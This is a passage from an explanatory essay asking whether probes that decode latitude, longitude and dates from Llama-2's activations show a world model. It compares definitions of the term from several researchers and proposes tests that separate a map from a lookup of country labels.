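That work depends on what counts as the input. Llama-2 receives tokens, not word counts. Adding up a weight for each token in a name gives at most the hints in its spelling, so the coordinates could meet the definition if it is read literally. But Li and colleagues are interested in a comparison with the training text as a whole, and Barenholtz makes that kind of comparison in a study of word statistics.

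A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output gives the modelled state. A network trained to report the mood of a review will obviously contain information about mood. Nobody trained Llama-2 to report coordinates, so the purpose of the test favours Gurnee and Tegmark, but it is less clear whether their result meets the definition. The output after a name is a list of 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, including pieces of country names. A weighted sum of so many scores might recover a place's rough location.

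A world model is *causal* if it helps determine the output. In the strong version, the modelled state must determine the output completely. Coordinates fail this test, because the word that follows "Paris" depends on much more than where Paris is. In the weaker version, the modelled state only has to control one aspect of the output. For example, in 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues studied a network that predicted the text of Amazon reviews, and found a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. Holding the neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and holding it at another made it write negative text. The neuron controlled the sentiment, though it did not determine the next character. An equivalent for Llama-2 would be to show that the encoded latitude controls the answers to questions about which of two cities is further north.

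Li and colleagues warn that a transformer may build and use a world model over many layers, so editing one layer can leave older information intact elsewhere. In Othello-GPT, editing several layers worked better than editing one. A failed edit at a single layer of Llama-2 would therefore be weak evidence that Llama-2 ignores its coordinates.

A *local* world model works only for some states of the world or in some contexts. Li and colleagues suspect this is the most we can expect from a general-purpose system. Any world model of geography in Llama-2 is at best local, since the probes did well on countries and badly on sites within New York City.

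None of these tests covers actions and their consequences. Li and colleagues deliberately define only what it takes to represent a state, and leave change to future work.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

For many people, the whole point of a model is prediction. In the 1940s the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. A store of locations or dates does not by itself anticipate anything. Although dates are facts about time, they are as fixed as locations, and a timeline that includes Napoleon's death can't show what would have followed if he had died ten years earlier. In the vocabulary of modelling, locations and dates are states, and the rules for how states change are dynamics.

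In *Language Models as World Models* (2024), the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas treats the difference between representing the world and modeling it as one of degree. He compares three models of the solar system. A printed map shows the sizes of the planets and their distances from the Sun, so a reader can work out how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury, even though that figure isn't printed on it. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, also shows where the planets will be at a later date. But its gears fix the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A physical simulation can, but it takes far more computation and more work to set up. Each model can be used to answer more questions than the one before. Andreas evaluates any model by which questions it can be used to answer and how much work it leaves to the user.

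He discusses the maps from Tegmark's group and the online debate about whether a map is a model at all, and he places language models somewhere between maps and orreries. He thinks that in ordinary text generation they look things up or carry out very simple simulations, and that they begin to handle harder questions only with extra computation, such as external tools or written intermediate steps. This was his judgement in August 2024. Systems that reason at length before answering have since become far more capable, but the decodable coordinates are still static, like a map.

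Andreas and his students have also decoded a state that changes. They gave a language model instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and a probe recovered the beakers' contents about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for guessing that nothing had changed. Andreas concedes that a network could achieve much of this by noting which words had applied to which beaker, for example whether someone had emptied it. Even so, the state in that experiment depended on events in the text, unlike the location of Vienna in Llama-2.

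The scale also affects what to expect from an experiment that edits an activation. Andreas describes an edit that made a language model treat Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple but did not change its information about Google, which Pichai actually leads. He compares the edit to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else. The rest of a paper map does not adjust to fit. An edit that moves Lyon north and leaves the other French cities where they were is therefore compatible with a map but not with a simulation.

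Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, adds a lower step to the scale, a look-up table that holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. She finds that the spaces produced by word co-occurrence, including those with place names, are the most map-like of the world models claimed for language models. She also points out that a person reads a printed map, but it is unclear what reads a map inside a network. The only confirmed reader of Gurnee and Tegmark's map is the researcher with a probe.

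Mitchell's own definition requires more than a map. She describes mental world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causal structure, are easy for the system to use, and are relevant to its tasks. Coordinates are compressed, since two numbers per place can replace a separate distance for every pair of places. They are relevant to predicting the text of travel guides. A probe can read them with a weighted sum, so they are easy for at least the probe to use. But they do not capture causal structure, because a latitude doesn't describe what causes what.

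Her use of "causal" shifts between the two essays. In *Part 1*, a model is causal if it captures causes in the world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she counts Othello-GPT's board as causal because changing it altered the predicted moves, so "causal" there means having effects inside the network. Coordinates could have such effects without capturing causes in the world. A critic who says that Llama-2's map is "not causal" may mean either, and only an experiment on the network can settle whether the map has effects inside it.

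In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and reward, "world model" has a narrower meaning. It is a system that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, and *t* counts time steps. The prediction is usually a set of probabilities. In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe a world model as a supposed stand-in for the environment that an agent experiences and acts upon, and note that researchers still disagree about what a world model is. Decodable coordinates and dates do not meet the reinforcement-learning definition, because they include no actions or transitions.

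Companies that sell simulated environments often use the term similarly. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) contrasts language models, which learn the statistical structure of text, with world models, which learn the statistical structure of space and time. Under that usage, a language model is not a world model, even if a map and a timeline can be decoded from its activations.

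### Judging by behaviour

Li and colleagues look inside the network, but other researchers define a world model by what a system can do. Keyon Vafa and colleagues adapt the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which treats two sequences of moves as leading to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. This lets them test a system without looking inside it. If two routes end at the same street corner, a system with a coherent model of the city should allow the same next turns after each. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that a network tested with this approach gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York without an accurate internal map.

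MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* illustrates a related standard by comparing Kepler with Newton. Both had ideas that worked well for one task, but Newton's also worked for new tasks. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger connection between behaviour and models. Under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and an observer can extract that model from the agent's choices.

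Li and colleagues reject purely behavioural definitions because of an example from tic-tac-toe. The game has only 255,168 complete sequences of moves, so a programmer could store the board that results from each one. The program would predict every board perfectly by looking it up, so under a behavioural definition it would count as having a perfect model of the game. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that it has any model, since people who argue about world models are mostly arguing about how a system works and whether its success will extend to new cases.

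A system can succeed at a task without representing the world, and it can fail despite having a good representation. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving her usual route home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school, and she later arrives home with them. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every possible road, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. If she arrives without the children, she may still have had a good map and met roadworks. Yetman concludes that no behaviour can prove that a system has a representation. The argument is strongest for a single trip. A habit of turning right would fail from most starting points in most cities, so success on many varied trips would leave few explanations other than a map or something equivalent to one. Richens and colleagues rely on this kind of variety.

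Internal and behavioural definitions of a world model can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave accurate sky coordinates when asked, but a probe of its activations produced a poor map. It would lack a good model of the sky under an internal definition applied at the point that Berdnikov and Liokumovich probed, but have one under a behavioural definition based on naming coordinates. A look-up table can also name coordinates, so a behavioural test would be informative only if it used varied tasks.

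### Understanding as a further demand

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that even a complete world model would fall short of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, define world models as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. One of their examples is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer built out of dominoes. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so chains of them can carry signals. To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input and tips over the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a particular row falls.

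When dominoes are arranged to test whether 641 is prime, one row stays standing. A world model of the dominoes could trace why, from each domino to the neighbours that never hit it. Gupta and Pruthi argue that this misses the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime. They argue similarly that a reader could check every step of a mathematical proof without grasping why the steps come in that order. Their last case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Someone could picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why heated elements give off light only at certain frequencies.

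They consider the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that this would make the idea impossible to refute, since one could handle any failure of understanding by adding the missing insight as another state. This answer works against a definition that places no limit on states, but it has less force against Mitchell's, which requires compression. A system that checked whether the input is prime instead of simulating thousands of dominoes would predict the final rows with much less computation, so requiring a compact model gives an independent reason to prefer the abstract state.

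Gupta and Pruthi question the inference from a world model to understanding, but they do not claim that AI systems are unable to understand. Anyone arguing from decodable coordinates to understanding therefore has to show both that the coordinates are evidence of a world model and that a world model is evidence of understanding. For example, a system might know where every port in Europe is without knowing why ports develop at river mouths.

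### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Marcus, in *muddles about models*, agrees with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that everything depends on what one means by a "model". He means a causal, semantic model, and in that sense he and Gurnee and Tegmark largely agree, since they say in their revised paper that they are not claiming a dynamic causal world model. Whether to call the coordinates "basic ingredients of a world model" is a choice of words that no further probe could settle.

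Marcus and Mitchell, both sceptics, also use "map" differently, though they do not disagree about what is in the activations. Marcus withholds the word from Llama-2's coordinates because he uses it for something a traveller could rely on. Mitchell calls such spaces map-like, using the word for one step on Andreas's scale.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what the terms meant. Davis bet that Llama-2 does not use the coordinates the probe finds, and if he is right, Tegmark's claim that the model is more than a parrot is hard to defend. Li and colleagues' causal test addresses that dispute. Their test for a learned model addresses whether Llama-2 contains more geographic information than word counts provide. People who define "world model" differently would still have to accept the results of both tests.

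Li and colleagues' formal tests for a learned, emergent and causal world model exclude the tic-tac-toe program in their example, but for reasons unrelated to its being a look-up table. Tic-tac-toe pieces never move or change sides, so the board is a simple function of the list of moves, and the program has not "learned" it in their sense. The board is also the program's output, so it is not emergent. A network that looks up coordinates could pass all three tests without performing any operation that relates one place to another. Suppose its first stage retrieves a stored latitude and longitude for each name, and its later layers use them to predict the names of countries. The coordinates are not a simple function of the spelling, they are not part of the requested output, and changing them changes the prediction.

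## How would a map behave differently from a list of coordinates?

Most sceptics would deny that a network has a world model if it only looks up coordinates, whatever formal tests it passes. But a complete list of coordinates contains all the information needed to draw a map, so sceptics need to state their objection more precisely. They can make it testable by asking what the network can do with the coordinates.

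### How a language model recalls a fact

The sceptical picture draws on research into ordinary factual recall. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds information to each token's vector separately.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how these parts work together when two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly. They blocked the last token from receiving information from chosen earlier tokens over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the name lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent, mostly in the middle and upper layers.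 Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") first and information about the name afterwards.

Geva and colleagues converted the activation at the name's last token into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary to see what it contains. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The early MLPs evidently supply most of the attributes, since switching them off at that token cut this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30 per cent.

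Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence. In 68 per cent of the sentences, the model's eventual answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer. That answer ranked about thousandth on average in the name's activation, so the heads do more than pass on the most prominent attribute. These rankings come from converting internal activations into vocabulary scores, which is approximate, especially in early layers. The experiments covered only facts that the models got right.

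Later work has kept the outline but complicated the details. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the standard picture, while noting that several mechanisms add up to produce an answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that when a name is a single token, more of the recall happens at the token after it, perhaps because one token leaves too little room to build up information. Many famous cities have one-token names, so a probe at the name itself may miss some of what the model retrieves about them. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that, in four openly available models, a year in the prompt changes the information at the name's last token to fit that year. The last token of the prompt also draws on the year directly, and the two contributions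 add up.

On this account, latitude is one more attribute of a name. Gurnee and Tegmark call a position in space or time "a particular kind of fact", and they expect the parts of the network that recall other facts to supply it. At the last token of "Vienna", the early layers would add information such as Austria, the Danube, and a rough population and latitude. The words that followed would determine which of these the attention heads extracted. No step involves another place. This is close to what Kambhampati means by "approximate retrieval", a phrase Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*.

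A small experiment shows why a probe would still work well on such a network. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random made-up facts. Each subject's vector came to resemble the sum of its attributes' vectors, and a small MLP selected the attribute that the question was about. A linear probe can read any one component, including a latitude, from an activation that is a sum of this kind. The lookup account therefore predicts linear decodability.

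Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the MLP and gave the network a new set of facts, with subject vectors built in the same way. The MLP still retrieved the new answers, so it had learned a general method of selection rather than the particular facts. That method works on any subject, but only one at a time. A map needs an operation that relates two or more positions.

### What an operation saves

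Suppose that a model had to be ready for any question about the distance between two of the 39,585 places on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. Without an operation that relates places, it would need a stored answer for every pair:

$$\frac{39{,}585 \times 39{,}584}{2} = 783{,}466{,}320$$

Two coordinates for each place make only 79,170 numbers, about one ten-thousandth as many. The short list can replace the long one only if something computes a distance from any two entries. On a sphere of radius *R*, the haversine formula does this for latitudes φ and longitudes λ:

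$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

For Oslo (59.9° N, 10.8° E) and Rome (41.9° N, 12.5° E), the formula gives about 2,000 kilometres. A network could store each city's coordinates as a separate fact and still have no way to compute the distance from them.

The saving is larger for dates, and the operation is simpler. Each of the 37,539 historical figures has one year of death, while the question "who died first?" can be asked about 704,569,491 pairs. Blanche of Castile died in 1252 and Dante in 1321, so comparing the two years gives their order even if no text mentions them together.

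These totals exaggerate the pressure on a real model to form a map, because no body of text states 783 million distances. A model that stored only the distances it had read might need a fairly short list. That list would be as long as the list of coordinates if it held 79,170 distances. Each distance involves two places, so this is an average of four distances per place. Paris appears in text with far more than four other places, but a minor railway station may appear with fewer. The argument that compression favours a map is therefore stronger for well-known places than for obscure ones.

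### When a list is a map

Defenders of the probing result have a good answer to the objection that the model merely looks up coordinates. The map in a satellite navigation device is a file of numbers, and it counts as a map because the device's software can compute the distance or a route between any two entries. A list is a map if its entries share one space and there are general operations on them.

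If that is right, the disagreement is a factual one about whether the network contains such operations and whether they use the coordinates that the probes decode. A model might answer questions about distance from other stored information, such as typical distances between countries, and never use the latitude in the activation.

The difficulty of the operation depends on the form of the coordinates. With latitude and longitude, the network has to compute the equivalent of several sines and cosines, and simply subtracting longitudes fails across the date line. Suva in Fiji (178° E) and Apia in Samoa (172° W) are 10 degrees of longitude apart, but 350 degrees apart on the scale that Gurnee and Tegmark's probe used.

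Points on a three-dimensional globe avoid both problems. The straight line through the Earth between two such points has length 2*R* sin(*d*/2*R*), where *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* is the distance over the surface. *HF-SID* (2026), a paper on local business search, notes that the two lengths agree to within 0.001% for places less than 100 kilometres apart. Over longer distances the straight line is noticeably shorter, but it always grows with *d*, so it still shows which of two cities is nearer. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a LessWrong post, describes a probe that recovered such coordinates from Llama-3-8B with an average error of 535 miles.

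Globe coordinates would also suit a transformer. If each position is a vector of length one, the dot product of two positions (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) equals the cosine of the angle between the places as seen from the Earth's centre. Attention heads already compute dot products between vectors from different tokens to decide how much information to pass along. They could therefore compare two positions in this way, although this doesn't show that any language model does so for geography.

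Researchers have found networks that store facts in a map-like way, though on artificial tasks. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorise which points in a graph are linked, and distinguished two forms of memory. In associative memory, the network's score for point *v*, given point *u*, is

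$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^{T}\, W\, \Phi(v)$$

Here Φ(*u*) is an arbitrary vector that serves only as a key, and all the links are in the table *W*. In geometric memory, there is no table:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

The vectors themselves carry the information, because points a few links apart have similar vectors even if they never appeared together in training.

The graph had separate paths leading out from one central point. Given only the far end of a path, the network had to predict the path's first point, as many as ten links away. The training data included all the individual links but only three-quarters of the complete paths. On the remaining paths, the networks were up to 100 per cent accurate, in graphs of up to 50,000 points. Learning to chain that many lookups with no guidance on the intermediate steps should be extremely hard, and when Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the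 networks' vectors as arbitrary keys, the networks failed. With geometric memory, the task takes a single step, because the two ends of a path lie close together.

The map-like arrangement appeared even when the networks trained only on individual links, and even where a table of links would have been just as compact, so compression is evidently not necessary for a map to form. Geometric memory retrieves facts only approximately, while a table retrieves them exactly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues stress that their evidence of reasoning comes only from symbolic tasks, and that results in ordinary language have been mixed. Their distinction is still useful for place names, because the two forms of memory give different answers to questions that go beyond what the network has stored.

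### Where the predictions differ

Let *p*(*a*) be the stored position of a place *a*. A lookup returns *p*(*a*) for a familiar name, and can answer a question about two places only if it contains an answer for that pair. A map has an operation *D* that gives the answer for any pair:

$$\text{answer}(a, b) = D\big(p(a),\, p(b)\big)$$

The same *D* applies to every pair, and to positions that belong to no name. The predictions in the table follow from this.

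| Test | Pure lookup | Map that the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about two places that never appear together in the training text | No better than a guess from general knowledge | As accurate as the stored positions allow |
| Move a city by changing its activation | The stated position changes and answers about other places stay as they were | Distances, directions and neighbours all change to fit the new position |
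| Teach the model a new place through a few relations | It can repeat those relations | It can work out the place's relations to other places |
| Ask about a position that has no name, such as a point in mid-ocean | No entry, so no basis for an answer | Distances and directions like those for any other position |
| Ask about a city that the probe misplaces | Any errors are unrelated to the probe's error | Distances are wrong in the direction that the misplacement implies |

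A coarse lookup could do well on the most obvious test, which is to estimate the distance between places that never appear together in the training text. Two hundred countries form only 19,900 pairs, and a model that had stored a typical distance for each pair could give a fair answer for Lyon and Osaka by treating them as France and Japan. It would be badly wrong about Strasbourg and Kehl, which face each other across the Rhine in different countries, and it would have no distance stored for two villages in the same French department, so pairs like these make a better test. Similarly, a model that had stored only centuries could usually tell which of two people died first, so a test on dates needs people from the same century.

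Another check is whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that covers direction, distance, borders and containment for districts in the United Kingdom, with a negated version of each relation. If Lyon is north of Marseille, then Marseille is not north of Lyon. Both facts follow from the two cities' latitudes on a map, but a store of separate relations could contain one without the other.

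The second row concerns intervention. An edit could move the model's position for Lyon five degrees north, to about 35 kilometres from Brussels. If the model uses a map, its distance from Lyon to London should then fall from about 735 kilometres to 355, and its distance from Lyon to Marseille should rise from 280 to 830. The distance from London to Marseille should stay the same. If only the latitude the model states for Lyon changes, the edit has altered an entry in a list. Answers about Lyon's country are less informative, because the model may store "France" as a separate attribute that the edit doesn't change.

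Researchers have run versions of this test on several kinds of network. *More than Correlation* (2023) applied it to representations of places in two small language models. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) applied it to a network trained on random walks through Manhattan. The edit moves a simulated taxi next to its destination, and the network's next move should then take it there.

Teaching the model a new place tests whether it can work out a position from a few distances. The distance from one known city puts the new place somewhere on a circle. Two distances usually leave two candidates, and a third, from a city that is not in line with the others, decides between them. Given distances to three of the 39,585 places, a model with a map could estimate the other 39,582, while a model with a lookup could only repeat the three. The new place should be far from all three cities, because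 otherwise the model could answer as if it were a suburb of the nearest one. Chu and colleagues guard against a similar shortcut by comparing their models' descriptions of locations with descriptions copied from the nearest training location.

Chu and colleagues treat geographic knowledge as a field, a function that gives a value for every point in a region, from which the training data supply only scattered samples. A model can recover a sample from memory, but it has to generalise to predict the value in an area without samples. A list has values only at its entries. One could therefore test for a map by asking the model which city is nearest to an unnamed position such as 40° N, 40° W, or by writing that position directly into an activation. Ordinary benchmarks tend not to include such positions. *GPSBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can handle coordinates, takes its places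 from a database of cities and contains no locations at sea, in deserts or near the poles.

### Davis's test

The test in the last row of the table comes from Ernest Davis's 2023 email, which Marcus printed. Davis did not work it out in detail, but it is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose the probe places Boston at 50° W, in the Atlantic, instead of its true 71° W. The table gives distances from Boston to two cities that the probe places correctly.

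| City | True distance from Boston | Distance from the misplaced Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 5,470 km | 3,820 km |
| Denver | 2,840 km | 4,540 km |

A model that worked from the misplaced position would put Boston about 1,650 kilometres too close to Madrid and 1,700 kilometres too far from Denver. Distances that are too short to the east and too long to the west would be evidence of a map. Large errors in both the probe's position and the model's stated distances would not be enough, because models have vaguer information about obscure towns, which is likely to make both worse whether or not one depends on the other.

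With many pairs, a researcher can calculate two errors for each pair of places *i* and *j*:

$$e^{\text{model}}_{ij} = \hat{D}_{ij} - D_{ij} \qquad e^{\text{probe}}_{ij} = d(\hat{p}_i, \hat{p}_j) - D_{ij}$$

If the model uses the decoded coordinates, the distance it states between two places should tend to be wrong in the same direction as the distance between the probe's estimates of their positions. Both should be too long or both too short, and the larger one error is, the larger the other should be. The same comparison works for dates. If the probe dates Dante's death to 1416 instead of 1321, the model should be inclined to put it after Petrarch's, which was in 1374.

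A positive result would be strong evidence for a map, because there is no obvious reason for unrelated stores to err in the same direction by similar amounts. A negative result is harder to interpret. Davis argued that anyone who denies that it counts against the map would have to explain why. One possible explanation is that the misplacement exists only in the probe's output, which is pulled towards the average of the probe's training data. Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating the strength of that pull and testing only the errors that remain. The model may also have memorised distances between famous cities, so less famous pairs make a fairer test. The results of such tests are evidence about whether models use their coordinates.

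The probe on Llama-2-7b had a median error of 95 years for the deaths of historical figures, and Blanche of Castile and Dante died 69 years apart. If the model could reliably order pairs this close, it would have to be using more precise information than the probe recovered, either elsewhere in the network or in a form the probe could not read.

### Answers worked out in writing

All these tests are harder to interpret if the model can write before it answers. Asked for the distance from Oslo to Rome, a current system may write down both cities' coordinates and the haversine formula, substitute the numbers and reach 2,000 kilometres. Each step is either recall of a stored fact or arithmetic on numbers it has already written. A model that stores coordinates only as a list could therefore pass the test on unseen pairs, because it works out the relation between the two places in the text.

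Ravfogel and colleagues show in theory how much writing out intermediate steps can help. Each of *N* subjects has *R* relations to other subjects, and a question may chain *k* of them, as in "the mother of the wife of x". In their constructions, a network that answers at once needs either an MLP whose width grows with *N* × *R* or vectors whose length grows roughly with *R* to the power *k*, which is 10,000 for ten relations and a chain of four. If the network writes down each intermediate answer, one layer is enough, and the vector length needs to grow only with *R* log *N* + *k*. Writing out the steps therefore removes much of the internal computation that a test for a map is meant to detect.

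A defender might object that the network and its written text form one system, and that this system does relate places to one another. That is a fair description of what the system can do, but we learn little from it about the coordinates that the probes decode, because the written numbers may come from somewhere else. Encyclopedias print Oslo's coordinates to several decimal places, and a model can memorise those digits separately from the rough position in its activations. This may explain the gap between gpt-oss-120b's accurate answers about the sky and its poor probe map.

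The most direct remedy is to ask for a one-word answer with no reasoning beforehand, for example whether Rome or Tunis is nearer to Oslo. If a model reasons at length by default, the experimenter has to switch that off. A correct answer must then come from computation inside the network, although it could still be a memorised comparison if the cities are well known. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because the network may have the positions and a way to compare distances, but too few layers to retrieve three positions and compare two distances before it has to answer.

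## Is the map in the model, in the probe or in the text?

The tests that separate a map from a list all assume that the activations hold positions in one shared space, but an accurate probe does not show that they do. Researchers train every probe on true latitudes and longitudes, so the shape of the resulting map may come from those coordinates. The layout may also be present in the training text, in which names occur near which other words. If so, a far simpler program than a transformer could extract it.

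### A map drawn from country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves explained how a probe could draw a good map from a network that stores no positions. Imagine a network that stores only which country each place is in. At the last token of a name, one number in the activation is 1 if the place is in France and 0 otherwise, another does the same for Spain, and a third for Japan. A probe fitted to the true latitudes will use each country's average latitude as a weight:

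$$\text{latitude} = 47\,x_{\text{France}} + 40\,x_{\text{Spain}} + 36\,x_{\text{Japan}}$$

Longitude works the same way, with weights of about 2, −4 and 138. The probe puts every place in France, including Lyon, Lille and Marseille, at 47° N, 2° E. With two hundred countries, this produces a recognisable map of the world with each country shrunk to a point.

This network contains no geography. Its activations for the three countries are equally far apart, so they don't place France nearer to Spain than to Japan. If the researcher had swapped the coordinates of Spain and Japan throughout the list, the probe would have fitted just as well.

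Barenholtz measured how accurately country alone predicts location on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of world places. A predictor that was given each place's true country, and predicted the average position of that country's places in the fitting data, reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-7b reached 0.88 for both, so its score can't show that the activations contain anything finer than the country. For dates of death, a predictor given only the century scored 1.00 after rounding.

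Barenholtz then tested whether the predictions captured relative position within countries, by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true positions and correlating what was left. Country labels alone would score 0. Llama-2-7b scored 0.35 for latitude, 0.23 for longitude and 0.12 for dates within centuries. Replacing every prediction with the average prediction for its true country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 or 0.94, so the differences the probe predicted within countries added more error than information.

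Still, Llama-2-7b holds more than country labels. Barenholtz removed from its activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, and R² fell to about zero. But a new probe fitted to the remainder ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. This is probably because nearly all the variance in position lies between countries, so a probe fitted to the full activations mostly distinguishes countries. The remainder cannot be a country label, but it could be a label for a smaller region, such as the state in "Iowa's Dallas County".

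### Leaving out a whole country

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to distinguish labels from positions with held-out block tests. They fitted a probe without the places in one country, tested it on that country, and repeated this for the other countries. If the activations held only country labels, the probe would have no useful weight for the missing country, so it would give all its places much the same uninformative estimate. The table shows the proximity errors for Llama-2-70b on all six lists, averaged over blocks. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

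| List | Block left out | Error with the block included | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes beat random guessing on every list, though not by much in New York. The error more than doubled for countries left out of the probe's training data. Larger models were not noticeably better on these countries, with errors of 0.170 at 7 billion parameters, 0.156 at 13 billion and 0.164 at 70 billion, even though R² on the same list rose with size.

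The error for historical figures hardly changed, but this test is easier. Leaving out the fourteenth century still leaves the thirteenth and the fifteenth, so the probe only has to interpolate. When Barenholtz divided the figures into five larger blocks with equal numbers of people, the R² for Llama-2-7b fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The median error was 509 years in the earliest block (ending in 1150), 337 years in the latest (beginning in 1815), and 97 to 133 years in the three middle blocks. Even the middle blocks' errors are large, since predicting 1492 for everyone who died between 1386 and 1599 would give a median error of about 53 years if the deaths were spread evenly.

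When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the countries left out of the probe's training data, the probe had placed them in the right relative position but the wrong absolute position. They took this as "weak evidence" that the network has learned coordinates of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

Region labels of several sizes would produce the same pattern. Suppose that the activation for a Peruvian town includes labels for both Peru and South America. If Peru is left out of the probe's training data, the probe can still learn from Brazil, Argentina and Colombia that the South America label goes with a point at about 15° S, 60° W. It then places every Peruvian town there, on the correct side of the world but about 1,750 kilometres from the middle of Peru. Labels for the Andes or for Spanish-speaking countries would improve the estimate, but the network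 still wouldn't have arranged places on a map. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of such features, with boundaries that don't match those of countries, could explain their results.

Barenholtz went further and left out whole continents, which removes the labels that neighbouring countries share. Probes on every representation he tested then predicted the missing coordinates less accurately than always guessing their average would have. For Llama-2-7b, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Probes would fail in this way on a representation made of region labels, but they might also fail on a perfect globe, because of the shape of the probe's target.

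### Lakes, songs and a mesh of reference points

The probe might also add up separate directions for different types of thing, such as one for the latitudes of cities and another for the latitudes of lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one type at a time out of the probe's training data. For Llama-2-70b, the average error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 on world places and stayed at 0.149 on historical figures, but it rose from 0.159 to 0.271 on entertainment. The probe still ordered the entertainment works well, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that it had shifted the dates, because songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades. Locations therefore seem to have a common format across most types of place. However, a country label would also carry over from one type to another, because a lake and a town in Finland share it.

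Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that probes with thousands of weights could memorise a great deal. They refitted the probes using only the activations' largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A few components were enough to put the predictions in roughly the right order, but a comparably high R² required many more. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the network represents space and time explicitly, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert the network's coordinates into degrees and years. But activations that varied mainly by continent would produce much the same result, because a few components that separate continents would put most places in rough order from west to east.

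Comparing linear probes with nonlinear ones doesn't show whether the model stores positions or labels either. A neural network with 256 neurons raised R² from 0.911 to 0.926 for world places in Llama-2-70b, but lowered it from 0.359 to 0.312 for New York. On headlines in Llama-2-7b, it scored 0.467, compared with 0.564 for the linear probe. This supports the claim that locations and dates are linearly decodable. But a nonlinear probe would also have little to add if the model stored only country labels, because a weighted sum is already the best way to turn those labels into coordinates.

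Another way to limit the probe's contribution is to fit almost nothing. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied the vectors that commercial embedding models return for whole texts. They defined a direction for time by subtracting the vectors of some early texts from those of some late ones, then ranked all the other texts by how closely their vectors pointed in that direction:

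$$d = \sum_{(p_1,\,p_2)} (p_1 - p_2), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

They report that the method recovers meaningful chronological and spatial order. A direction built from a few pairs has little room to memorise a map. But their time data were State of the Union addresses and news articles, which are full of references to their own period, so a model can order them without having stored a date for any name.

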